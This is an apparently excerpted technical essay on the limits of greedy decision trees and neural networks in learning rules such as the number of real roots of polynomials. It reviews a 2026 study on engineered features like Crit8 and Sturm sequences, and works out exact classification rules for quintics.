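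In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) give a nearly complete account of which rules defeat greedy trees. They consider d inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, only a few of which matter. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products, for example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. They say a function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. This example has the property, since x₃ is the only new input in the last term. The product x₁x₂ on its own lacks it, because it adds two inputs at once.

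| Examples needed | Greedy tree | Best-fitting tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rule has the property | grows as log d | grows as log d |
| Rule lacks the property | grows exponentially with d | grows as log d |

The top left entry also requires that the terms do not happen to cancel. When the property is missing, x₁ and x₂ each give no information until the tree has tested the other. Tan and colleagues show that random forests, which average many greedy trees, have the same weakness. Rules that nearly lack the property are also hard to learn. For αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with a small α, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as 1/α² until it reaches the exponential limit, so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that number by a hundred.

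These theorems concern idealised data. Tan and colleagues accept that real datasets are unlikely to have evenly distributed binary inputs, and *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) acknowledges that real data seldom resemble a pure product of signs. The paper therefore also proves limits on greedy trees for monotone rules, in which raising an input can never lower the answer. These limits are still theoretical, but they apply to a much more ordinary kind of rule.

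Quadratic polynomials have a partial version of this problem. Multiplying ax² + bx + c by −1 reverses the signs of all three coefficients without changing the roots. So if the coefficients are distributed symmetrically around zero, the sign of a alone doesn't indicate whether the roots are real, and neither does the sign of c. Together the two signs settle half of all cases, because b² − 4ac is positive whenever a and c have opposite signs.

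Similarly, replacing x by −x in a monic quintic reverses the signs of three of the five coefficients (those of x⁴ and x², and the constant term) without changing the number of real roots. A test at zero on any of those three therefore has no gain as a first test. Greedy programs can still start with the other two coefficients, which give some information, but they have poor guidance about which tests to choose next.

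Programs that look further ahead can repair this. ID3's predecessor, the Concept Learning System, explored possible trees to a fixed depth before choosing each test, but Quinlan dropped this to save computation. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) proposes scoring tests by small groups of columns instead of single ones. Rudin writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that newer programs can find accurate trees with few leaves in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. She argues that people have blamed decision trees in general for the failings of CART, the greedy program that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. That is a fair point about greedy search, but even the best possible tree for the parabola needs about 45 leaves to get within 1%, because it still has to approximate the curve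 with boxes.

### What a network does with the same columns

A neural network avoids both problems to a large extent, because its units form weighted sums of the columns and then bend them. Four ReLUs can determine the sign of xy exactly. They compute the positive parts of x + y, −x − y, x − y and y − x. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts the others, which gives

|x + y| − |x − y|

The expression |x + y| − |x − y| is positive exactly when x and y have the same sign. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and for x = 0.5 and y = −0.2, it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

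Training can find such weights from a reasonable amount of data. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn exclusive or from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the number of columns, while a greedy tree needs exponentially many. But for a product of k signs, the guarantee they cite requires about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, which is a hundred million for five signs among 100 columns.

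Bending also suits curves. In the rectangle of quadratics, a small network could predict "real" whenever

c ≤ −1/48 + b/6 + ReLU(b − 2/3)/3 + ReLU(b − 4/3)/3

The right-hand side is a line with two bends, so three straight pieces replace the parabola. This approximation misclassifies about 0.6% of the rectangle, while the tree with 50 leaves misclassifies 1%. Doubling the number of sloping pieces cuts the error to roughly a quarter, while doubling the number of the tree's steps only halves it. With five inputs, halving the error takes about four times as many flat pieces or 16 times as many boxes. A network also doesn't have to store each piece separately, because every unit's bend runs across the whole space and helps form many pieces.

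The inequality above accurately describes where the boundary lies between b = 0 and b = 2, but nothing in it suggests squaring b, which is why the boundary lies there. The bends are at 2/3 and 4/3 only because those points divide the range evenly, and a network trained on another sample could put them elsewhere and do about as well. Above b = 2, the last piece continues in a straight line. At b = 10 it reaches 7.6, although b²/4 is 25, so this network also gets x² + 10x + 20 wrong.

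Trained networks have the same problem. When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested quartics, polynomials of degree four, with coefficients up to ten times as large as in training, the networks' balanced accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. Trees given the exact algebraic quantities as input columns stayed at 100% for degrees two, three and four. Those trees also needed 50 to 100 examples to become nearly perfect, while the networks needed thousands. The networks' results are consistent with a model that follows the boundary piece by piece, but they don't rule out that the network computes something close to a formula within its training range.

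### Attributes made by hand

Tree-building programs have depended on well-chosen input columns from the start. Quinlan developed ID3 around 1979 in response to a challenge from the British AI researcher Donald Michie. The challenge used chess endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. A program had to decide whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves, using only features that described patterns on the board. ID3 found correct and very fast rules for losses within two and three plies (a ply is one move by one player).

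Like the discriminant, these patterns added no information to the raw inputs, which were the squares the four pieces stood on, but they made short rules possible. For example, a single yes-or-no feature can record whether the rook and the knight are on the same file, one of the eight columns of the board. A tree that has only the two file numbers needs a separate leaf for each of the eight ways to answer "yes", and more leaves for the "no" cases.

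Quinlan called a set of attributes inadequate if two training examples agreed on all of them but belonged to different classes, since no rule based on those attributes could tell the two apart. If the attributes are adequate, some tree classifies every training example correctly. Raw coefficients easily meet this condition. A tree with enough leaves could memorise all 40,000 quintics, but it would be of little use for classifying new ones. Quinlan preferred the simpler of two correct trees because he considered it more likely to capture a real relationship.

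He also reported that experts often recognised little in the trees built for their own field, and he considered this the main obstacle to building large expert systems by machine learning. He described a remedy from Alen Shapiro, whose method divided a problem into intermediate concepts and built a small tree for each. In one case it replaced a large and completely opaque tree with nine small ones that each "made sense" to an expert. In Shapiro's chess work, people who knew the endgames supplied the concepts and the examples.

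Other researchers tried to automate this step. Morik, Bergadano and Buntine (1994), in a *Guest Editorial* for *Machine Learning*, credit Ryszard Michalski with naming the effort "constructive induction" in 1983. The term covers any learning method that generates descriptors that were not in the input data. To explain why such methods were needed, Michalski, Bloedorn and Wojtusiak point out in *data-driven constructive induction* that most learning programs search for the best rule using a given set of terms, which works well if an expert has already chosen attributes with a simple relation to the answer.

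The program CITRE builds features automatically, in a loop. Matheus (1990), in *Adding Domain Knowledge to SBL through Feature Construction*, tested it on the 958 possible final boards of tic-tac-toe, 626 of which are wins for x. The inputs were the contents of the nine squares.

1. It grew a tree from the current columns.
2. It took pairs of neighbouring conditions on the branches that led to "win for x", and joined each pair with "and". One such feature might be "x in the top left square and x in the top middle square".
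3. It added the new features as columns and grew another tree, in which a pair could combine with a third condition to form a complete line.
4. It stopped when the tree offered no new pairs.

With the larger training sets, this raised accuracy by more than 15% over the same tree-builder without new features. It also took over 700 times as much computing time with 500 examples, and the final trees were longer than necessary. Part of the extra time is due to the number of candidates, since there are 2,268 ways to specify the contents of three squares and only eight of them are winning lines for x.

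Matheus built some knowledge of board games into CITRE. Two constraints limited it to features that joined adjacent squares and had the same piece in both. Another operation copied each useful feature to other parts of the board. Together, these kept most of the gain in accuracy and produced shorter trees in less computing time than the unconstrained version. Matheus considered such help necessary in practice because there are usually too many possible features to search. CITRE constructed the features itself, but a person still supplied hints about what a good one would look like.

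CITRE was also limited to joining conditions with "and", so, like the rule-extraction methods, it could not have constructed b² − 4ac. According to *Constructive Induction on Domain Information*, another paper from the same period, constructive induction reduced but did not eliminate learning programs' sensitivity to how people described the examples.

### When a simple model is enough

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when the data have meaningful features, algorithms tend to differ little in accuracy. She concluded that people should train a readable model from the start. If that model is as accurate as the network, there is no reason to extract rules from the network.

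One of her group's examples uses a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition in explaining black-box models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a paper by Rudin and co-authors, presents a single small decision tree for this dataset with a test accuracy of 72.3%, comparable to that of the best deep networks and boosted trees (large collections of trees, each trained to correct the ones before it).

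Rudin had seen the same pattern in a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included dispatchers' notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. As Rudin recalls, none of the complex methods improved on logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the columns. Power engineers could also read the simpler model and point out errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions.

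Rudin's explanation starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Noise helps cause this. When outcomes are partly random, a complex model tends to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. This pushes the analyst towards simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large, and simple functions can closely approximate complex ones, the set probably includes a simple model. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Well-optimised trees and scorecards qualify, as do models that add up a separate curve for each column.

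The argument's two conditions don't always hold. Rudin says the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise, where the input fully determines the answer. Her main example is computer vision, where a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing, and she accepts that they have made a huge difference there. Pixels are also very far from meaningful columns, since you can tell almost nothing about what is in a picture from the brightness of one pixel.

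Rudin's claim also assumes that a person has engineered the features before anyone compares the models, since she describes meaningful features as "constructed as part of the data science process". Her advice is sound for such data, as the small gaps between trees and networks on standard benchmarks suggest.

Counting the real roots of a polynomial resembles vision more than credit scoring. The coefficients determine the answer, so there is no noise to create a large set of equally good models, and a single coefficient carries little information about the answer. Rudin's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a simple model trained on raw coefficients will match a network.

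## What happened when a feature was withheld and then supplied?

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub ran this comparison in a study published in February 2026. They trained neural networks, decision trees and other models to predict how many real roots a polynomial has, first from the coefficients alone and then with engineered features added. The main experiment used the 40,000 random quintics described earlier. Roots that aren't real come in pairs, so a quintic has one, three or five real roots, and these were the three classes.

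The 63 engineered features came from classical methods of studying roots. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub added them to the raw coefficients in groups to see how much each group helped. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, training each model on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every part had been the test set. They did this with 20 random seeds and averaged the results. The quintic scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing scores about 33%.

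### Quadratics, cubics and quartics

Mathematicians have long had exact tests for lower-degree polynomials, and trees did very well once they were given the right features. The ratio b²/ac gave the tree a perfect score on quadratics, though it is slightly less convenient than b² − 4ac because it needs a cut at zero as well as one at 4. If ac is positive, the roots are real exactly when b²/ac ≥ 4. If ac is negative, the roots are always real but the ratio is never above zero, so a single cut at 4 would misclassify these quadratics.

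| Quadratic | b²/ac | Roots |
|---|---|---|
| x² − 4x + 3 | 5.3 | real |
| x² − 4x + 5 | 3.2 | not real |
| x² − 4x − 5 | −3.2 | real |

For cubics the column was β²/α³, and the tree again scored 100%, with a threshold near 4. To see where the 4 comes from, take the cubic x³ + Ax² + Bx + C and substitute x = y − A/3. This shifts every root by the same amount, so the number of real roots stays the same, and it removes the squared term. The result is

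y³ − 3αy + β, where α = A²/9 − B/3 and β = 2A³/27 − AB/3 + C

The substitution gives −AB/3 as the middle term of β, although Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's paper prints it differently. As a check, the cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3 is x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, so β = −16 + 22 − 6 = 0. This is correct because the shift moves the roots to −1, 0 and 1, giving y³ − y, which has no constant term.

If α is positive, the curve has a peak of height β + 2α√α at y = −√α and a trough of height β − 2α√α at y = √α. It crosses zero three times exactly when the peak is above zero and the trough is below, which means β lies between −2α√α and 2α√α. Squaring gives β² < 4α³, or β²/α³ < 4.

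If α is negative, the curve has no peak or trough and crosses zero only once. But the ratio β²/α³ is then zero or negative, so it is below 4, as it is for cubics with three real roots. The tree therefore needs another cut at zero to separate the two groups.

| Cubic | α | β | β²/α³ | Real roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ − 3x + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x³ − 3x + 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| x³ + 3x + 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

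With a column containing 4α³ − β², the rule would need only one test, at zero. So even someone who knows the right quantity can make the rule longer or shorter by how they write the quantity.

Quartics need more than one quantity. A similar shift turns any quartic into the form x⁴ + px² + qx + r, whose discriminant is

16p⁴r − 4p³q² − 128p²r² + 144pq²r − 27q⁴ + 256r³

A quartic x⁴ + px² + qx + r has two real roots if its discriminant is negative. If the discriminant is positive, it has four real roots when p is negative and p² is greater than 4r, and none otherwise. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 4 has four real roots (−2, −1, 1 and 2) and x⁴ + 5x² + 4 has none, although both have a discriminant of 5,184. Trees with engineered features scored 99.4% on quartics, while networks trained on the raw coefficients scored 95.4%, so the readable model was also more accurate when it had suitable features.

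### Quintics

Ruffini and Abel showed by 1824 that no general formula gives the roots of a quintic using only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on). It is still possible to count the real roots. *A Method for Locating the Real Roots of the Symbolic Quintic Equation* (2021) refers to a complete classification of the quintic's roots, and points out that someone who knows the stationary points can find an interval around each real root.

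The most useful of the 63 features, Crit8, is based on the polynomial's critical points, the values of x at which its curve is momentarily level. To calculate it, one evaluates the polynomial at each critical point in order and counts how often the sign changes from one value to the next.

| Quintic | Critical points | Values there | Crit8 | Real roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ − 5x + 5 | −1, 1 | 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
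| x⁵ − 5x + 3 | −1, 1 | 7, −1 | 1 | 3 |
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x | −1.64, −0.54, 0.54, 1.64 | 3.6, −1.4, 1.4, −3.6 | 3 | 5 |

Each sign change means that the curve crosses zero between two critical points, so Crit8 is closely related to the number of real roots.

With the raw coefficients alone, the network scored 84.3% and the tree 59.9%. When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub added Crit8 as a column, the tree rose to 84.2%, almost matching the network's earlier score, and the network rose to 89.9%. The gap between them shrank from 24.4 points to 5.7.

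The best tree distilled from a network later in the study reduces to a short rule: no sign changes means one real root, one means three, and two or more mean five. But applying the rule requires first solving a quartic equation to find the critical points. It is also less reliable than the rules for lower degrees, since the tree with Crit8 still scored well below 100%.

The other groups of features made much less difference.

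| Columns | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficients | 84.3% | 59.9% |
| With Sturm sequences | 85.2% | 62.1% |
| With Newton sums | 83.0% | 63.0% |
| With critical-point features | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| With a mixed set of symbolic features | 80.5% | 61.4% |
| With all 63 features | 87.0% | 68.2% |

Newton sums are the sum of the roots, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on, which can be computed from the coefficients without finding the roots. The quadratic x² + bx + c shows why they may not help a tree much. The sum of its roots is s₁ = −b and the sum of their squares is s₂ = b² − 2c, so the discriminant b² − 4c equals 2s₂ − s₁². A tree with s₁ and s₂ as columns still has to use boxes to approximate the curve 2s₂ = s₁², where the discriminant is zero.

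A Sturm sequence starts with the polynomial and its derivative and continues with the remainders from repeated division, each with its sign reversed. The number of distinct real roots is the number of sign changes in the sequence at large negative x minus the number at large positive x. Although the full sequence determines the answer, adding the Sturm columns raised the tree's score by only about two points.

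*Galois groups of polynomials and neurosymbolic networks* (2025) also proposes training networks on supplied features, for the related problem of predicting a polynomial's Galois group. This group describes the symmetries among the polynomial's roots and determines whether the roots can be expressed using radicals. The paper describes finding or creating suitable features as key to its approach, and suggests classical invariants and features based on how the roots are distributed.

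### How well can a network do with raw coefficients?

A network given raw coefficients could probably score higher than 84.3%. When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub varied the number of examples, the quintic networks were still improving at 5,000, the largest number in that test. The main experiment used 32,000, but few of those may have come from the hardest class.

Quintics with five real roots can be rare. In Zhao's undergraduate thesis, *Machine Learning and Real Roots of Polynomials* (2019), only 29 of 10,000 random quintics had five real roots, while 6,630 had one and 3,341 had three. The coefficients, including the leading one, varied over whole numbers from −100 to 100, so the shares in Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's data may be quite different. At Zhao's rate, 32,000 training examples would include about 93 quintics with five real roots.

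Balanced accuracy gives the few quintics with five real roots a third of the total weight. A network that correctly classified 99% of the quintics with one real root, 99% of those with three and 55% of those with five would score 84.3%. The score is therefore compatible with a network that is nearly always right outside that rare class, though the actual errors may follow another pattern.

Earlier work also reported good results from coefficients alone. In *Determining the number of real roots of polynomials through neural networks*, Mourrain, Pavlidis and colleagues (2006) found that networks could count real roots with high accuracy even when the training set was much smaller than the test set. Zhao trained one network on polynomials of degrees three to six and measured about 97% accuracy on randomly drawn examples.

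The 97% accuracy compares with 72% for always choosing the most common answer for each degree. Only 32 of the 40,000 polynomials had five or six real roots, so a network could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

Zhao's other dataset is more informative because it was balanced, with 2,000 polynomials for each number of real roots from zero to six. The network still scored about 95%, which is therefore close to a balanced accuracy. This figure isn't directly comparable with 84.3%, since it includes cubics and quartics, which are easier. Part of the difference may also be due to the training data, which included about 1,600 quintics with five real roots.

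Zhao attributed the success to the type of network. An ordinary network had done badly as the degree of the polynomials rose, so Zhao switched to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which can process its input in steps and carry information from one step to the next, reasoning that the order of the coefficients matters. But the code in the thesis feeds in all seven coefficients in a single step, so there is no information from earlier steps to carry over. Zhao had also given the ordinary network a much harder test, with polynomials of up to degree 18.

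A more likely advantage is that LSTM units multiply together quantities computed from the inputs, whereas ReLUs only take weighted sums and set negative results to zero. This could help because discriminants consist of products of coefficients, but the thesis doesn't test the idea.

### A formula or an approximation?

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub compared their networks, trained on raw coefficients, with trees that were given the exact algebraic quantities, or Crit8 for quintics. They wanted to find out whether the networks computed something like a formula or only fitted the boundary piece by piece. They varied the range of the coefficients, the number of training examples and the amount of noise, using five-fold cross-validation with three seeds.

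On much larger coefficients, the quartic network's accuracy fell by about 12 points, while the trees for degrees two to four stayed at 100%. But this test was easy for the trees. Multiplying a, b and c by ten multiplies both b² and ac by a hundred, so b²/ac doesn't change and the threshold of 4 still works.

A person could also have supplied mathematical knowledge here by rescaling the inputs. Multiplying a polynomial by a nonzero constant leaves its roots unchanged, so when the leading coefficient varies too, one can divide each polynomial by its largest coefficient before giving it to the network. The overall scale would then not affect the network's output.

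The trees needed far fewer training examples than the networks, which is also unsurprising, because a tree with the right column only has to locate one or two thresholds. The number of examples a tree needs is a poor measure of how hard it was to find the column.

When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to quartic coefficients, both models' accuracy fell to about 72%. Changing the coefficients changes the polynomial, so the original label may no longer be right. For instance, x² − 4x + 3.9 has real roots, but adding 0.2 to the last coefficient gives x² − 4x + 4.1, which has none. A perfect rule would classify the altered quadratic correctly but be marked wrong. This test therefore can't distinguish a formula from a good approximation.

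Other evidence comes from polynomials close to the boundary. In *Machine learning the real discriminant locus*, Bernal, Hauenstein and colleagues (2020) trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 units on 10,000 random quadratics of the form x² + bx + c, with b and c between −1 and 1, and another on cubics of the form x³ + bx + c. They compared both with a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. The table gives the accuracy on points just either side of the boundary.

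| Trained on evenly spread points | Quadratics | Cubics |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.6% | 78.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The nearest-neighbour method was close to guessing, because the nearest stored example was on the wrong side of the boundary about half the time. The networks did much better, so they had learned more than a list of cases. But the cubic network fell well short of the 100% that an exact discriminant would have scored. The boundary for these cubics, 4b³ + 27c² = 0, has a sharp point at the origin, which makes it harder to fit than the smooth parabola for quadratics.

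The networks also scored 100% on evenly spread points, but they may have been trained on those same points, since the paper lists only one set of 10,000 for both training and testing.

Bernal and colleagues improved the networks by choosing better training examples. Their program draws a line in a random direction through a random point, calculates where the line crosses the discriminant's boundary, and adds an example just before and just after each crossing. Networks trained on these examples scored 100% on the evenly spread points, for both quadratics and cubics. People supplied their knowledge of the discriminant through the training data instead of an extra column, which made the networks more accurate but did not make their weights easier to read.

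They used the same approach on a model of oscillators that influence one another, as in power grids or groups of flashing fireflies. With four oscillators, the discriminant is a polynomial of degree 48, which is too complex to use as a readable rule. With three, a good map of the boundary was enough for their program to start from a nearby stored example and find the real solutions. This took under 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.33 seconds for the standard method.

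Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub conclude that their networks learned a geometric approximation of the boundary, tied to the training data. They found no sign of a symbolic invariant, meaning a quantity like the discriminant that gives the right answer at any scale. They also argue that people can't easily turn such an approximation into an explicit rule without supplying features themselves.

The experiments are good evidence against an exact formula but weaker evidence against an approximate one. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so even one that approximated the discriminant, b² − 4ac, within its training range would need many training examples, make mistakes near the boundary and go wrong on much larger coefficients. It could therefore fail these tests in the same ways as a network that had learned only the shape of the boundary.

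Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub did not examine the networks' internal activations, and they accept that these may contain some algebraic structure in a form that distillation can't extract. They add that other ranges of coefficients might give different results, and that numerical errors may have mislabelled polynomials whose roots nearly coincide. They also note that they did not try transformers or networks designed around the problem's symmetries.

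They suggest that the quintic network may have learned something similar to Crit8, because adding the column raised its score by only 5.6 points, compared with 24.3 for the tree. But the network also had less room to improve. Crit8 removed about 36% of the network's shortfall from 100% and about 61% of the tree's, a smaller difference. If the network had already computed Crit8 accurately, adding it should have made no difference.

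### What the distilled tree shows

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also distilled a quintic network into a decision tree, and the extraction looks successful. The tree agreed with the network on 98.9% of test cases. They measured each feature's importance with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each contributed. Crit8 accounted for 97.5% of the total importance, about 146 times as much as the next most important feature.

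However, this network had received all 63 features, including Crit8. The tree shows that a network given Crit8 relies heavily on it, or at least behaves as if it does. It doesn't show what the other network, which scored 84.3% from raw coefficients, had learned. The extracted rule includes Crit8 because a person had already put it among the inputs.

The fidelity figure is also hard to interpret because it isn't balanced across the classes, so it doesn't measure how closely the tree follows the network on the rare quintics with five real roots. At Zhao's rate, a test set of 8,000 quintics would contain about 23 of these. The tree and the network disagree on 1.1% of cases, or 88 out of 8,000, so in principle they could disagree on all 23. The tree must still classify some of them correctly, since its balanced accuracy is 84.6% and a tree that missed them all could score at most 66.7%.

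Comparing the distilled tree with trees trained directly on the data shows what the network did contribute.

| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network with all 63 features | 87.0% |
| Tree distilled from that network | 84.6% |
| Tree trained on the data with all 63 features | 68.2% |
| Tree trained on the data with critical-point features | 84.2% |

The tree trained directly on all 63 features scored 16 points lower than the tree given only the critical-point features and raw coefficients, even though it also had Crit8. The extra columns probably gave the greedy program more chances to choose tests that fitted chance patterns in the training data, especially in branches with few examples. The 63-feature tree's scores also varied more between runs. For this tree, a person had to leave out the unhelpful features as well as supply the useful one.

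Distillation largely made up for that. The distilled tree had the same 63 columns to choose from and did about as well as the tree trained without a network on only the critical-point features, which people had selected. The network's predictions may have been cleaner training targets than the original labels, although differences in how the program limited the two trees could also have contributed. If the improvement did come from the network, the network helped to pick a good feature from a list that people had written.

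A more direct experiment would distil the network that saw only raw coefficients into a tree that has Crit8 as an input, and report how often the two agree on each class. The network and a tree trained with Crit8 have almost the same balanced accuracy (84.3% and 84.2%), but they may misclassify different quintics. If the distilled tree reproduced the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, that would be evidence that the network had learned something close to Crit8 by itself.

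## Was the supplied feature the exact rule?

Crit8 does not always determine how many real roots a quintic has, although a small correction would make it exact. The analysis here follows from Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's definition of Crit8 and elementary facts about curves, but it is not in their study. It assumes that the quintic is monic and has no repeated roots, which is true of practically every quintic with random coefficients.

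### The two missing signs

A monic quintic p(x) is negative far to the left and positive far to the right. Between two neighbouring critical points the curve only rises or only falls, so it crosses zero at most once. It does cross if its values at the two points have opposite signs. The same reasoning applies to the left of the first critical point, where the curve starts out negative, and to the right of the last, where it ends up positive. If the critical points in order are c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, the exact rule is

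number of real roots = number of sign changes in −, p(c₁), p(c₂), …, p(cₖ), +

Crit8 leaves out the minus at the start and the plus at the end, so it counts only the roots between critical points and misses any root to the left or right of them all.

- If a quintic has five real roots, it has four critical points, one in each gap between neighbouring roots. The two outermost roots lie outside the critical points, so Crit8 is 3.
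- If it has three real roots, Crit8 is 1 when both outermost roots lie outside the critical points and 2 when only one does. It can't be 3, because the four values would then have the signs −, +, −, +. The first critical point would be a peak and the second a trough, and the curve can't fall from a negative value to a positive one.
- If it has one real root, Crit8 is 1 when the root lies between critical points and 0 otherwise.

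The next table compares these results with the rule that Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub took from their distilled tree.

| Crit8 | Actual number of real roots | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Three quintics, all with coefficients in the study's range, show one correct answer and two kinds of error.

| Quintic | Values at the critical points | Crit8 | Sign changes with both ends | Published rule |
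|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x | 3.6, −1.4, 1.4, −3.6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| x⁵ − x⁴ − 5.9x³ + 4.3x² + 8.2x | 5.0, −2.4, 6.6, 2.3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| x⁵ − (25/6)x³ + (15/2)x | −4.29, −4.33, 4.33, 4.29 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Factoring confirms the counts. The first quintic is x(x − 1)(x + 1)(x − 2)(x + 2), with five real roots. The second is x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x² − 4x + 4.1), and the quadratic factor has discriminant 16 − 16.4 = −0.4, so the only real roots are 0, −1 and −2. The third is x(x⁴ − (25/6)x² + 15/2). The quartic factor is a quadratic in x² with discriminant 625/36 − 30, about −12.6, so the only real root is 0.

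Each of the two counterexamples belongs to a whole region of quintics that the published rule gets wrong, because a small enough change to any coefficient leaves all the signs unchanged. The algebra doesn't show how often random quintics fall in such regions.

Moving the second threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 would correct every quintic with a Crit8 of 2. When Crit8 is 1, the tree also needs the sign of p(c₁), because there are three real roots if p(c₁) is positive and one if it is negative. A tree with these four tests would be exact, but none of the ten critical-point columns in the study records that sign.

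Under this definition, a Crit8 of 3 occurs only with five real roots, so a tree could classify that whole class correctly with one threshold. If the tree that scored 84.2% did so, it must have averaged about 76% on the other two classes. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub report no breakdown by class, so it isn't clear where the errors were.

### Sturm's theorem and a tree with two tests

Sturm sequences, which Charles-François Sturm introduced in 1829, also give an exact rule. Each new term is the negated remainder from dividing one term by the next. For x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x, the derivative is 5x⁴ − 15x² + 4. Dividing the quintic by its derivative gives a quotient of x/5 and a remainder of −2x³ + 3.2x, so the third term is 2x³ − 3.2x. Three more divisions complete the sequence.

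1. x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x
2. 5x⁴ − 15x² + 4
3. 2x³ − 3.2x
4. 7x² − 4
5. (72/35)x
6. 4

V(x) is the number of sign changes in the sequence at x, ignoring zeros. By Sturm's theorem, the number of distinct real roots between a and b is V(a) − V(b), provided neither a nor b is a root.

The theorem works because V drops by one whenever x passes a root of the polynomial and doesn't change anywhere else. Just before a root, the polynomial and its derivative have opposite signs, and just after it they have the same sign, so one sign change disappears. When a later term passes through zero, the terms on either side of it have opposite signs because of the reversed remainders. Those three terms have one sign change both before and after, so V stays the same.

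To count all the real roots, we take a far to the left and b far to the right. Each term then has the sign of the part with the highest power of x. In the sequence above, all six leading coefficients are positive, so there are no sign changes far to the right. Far to the left, the terms of odd degree are negative and the signs alternate, which gives five changes. The count is 5 − 0 = 5.

One of these two numbers is enough if the sequence has all six terms. Their degrees are then 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each neighbouring pair has one odd and one even degree. Moving from far right to far left reverses the sign of only the odd one. Every pair that had a sign change loses it, and every pair that had none gains one. With five pairs,

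number of real roots = 5 − 2 × (sign changes at plus infinity)

| Quintic | Signs of the six leading coefficients | Changes at plus infinity | Changes at minus infinity | Real roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x | + + + + + + | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x⁵ − x⁴ − 5.9x³ + 4.3x² + 8.2x | + + + + − − | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| x⁵ − (25/6)x³ + (15/2)x | + + + − + + | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A decision tree whose only input is the number of sign changes at plus infinity needs two tests. It predicts five real roots if that number is at most 0.5, three if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and one if it is above 1.5.

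The tree can fail when a term is missing from the Sturm sequence. The sequence for x⁵ − 5x + 3 jumps from degree 4 to degree 1 and has only four terms, all with positive leading coefficients. It therefore has no sign changes at plus infinity, and the tree would predict five real roots when there are three. The full theorem still gives the correct count, because it subtracts the zero sign changes at plus infinity from the three at minus infinity. Such cases occur only when the coefficients satisfy an exact equation, which almost never happens at random.

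Gonzalez and Weinberg (2019), in *Real Univariate Quintics*, turned the Sturm sequence into conditions on the coefficients themselves. For x⁵ + px⁴ + qx³ + rx² + sx + t, the signs of the last four leading coefficients depend on four expressions called L3, L2, L1 and D. The simplest is L3 = 2p² − 5q, and D is the discriminant of the quintic. When no two roots coincide,

- there are three real roots if D is negative
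- there are five if D, L3, L2 and L1 are all positive
- there is one if D is positive and at least one of the others is not.

With these four expressions as columns, a tree needs four tests, each with a threshold of zero. It also handles x⁵ − 5x + 3 correctly, because D is negative (−546,875).

Gonzalez and Weinberg's conditions give an algebraic boundary between the classes for quintics, though a long one. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub cite the Abel–Ruffini theorem to explain why quintics have no clean algebraic boundary, but that theorem is about formulas for the roots, not about counting them.

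### The low score with Sturm features

A tree with correct Sturm columns should therefore classify practically every quintic correctly. The study's tree scored only 62.1%. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub describe columns that count sign changes at plus and minus infinity and at −10, −1, 0, 1 and 10. The two-test tree needs the column for plus infinity, which a greedy program should find easily because that column alone separates all three classes.

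The score conflicts with the theorem, so the problem is probably in how the study computed the columns or limited the trees. Two other results make the columns the more likely cause. First, the same columns barely helped the network, and limits on tree size can't explain that. Second, the tree that scored 84.2% with critical-point features must have had at least three leaves, because a tree with two leaves can name only two of the three classes and can't score above 66.7%. The Sturm rule needs only three leaves, so if both trees had the same limits, tree size probably wasn't the problem.

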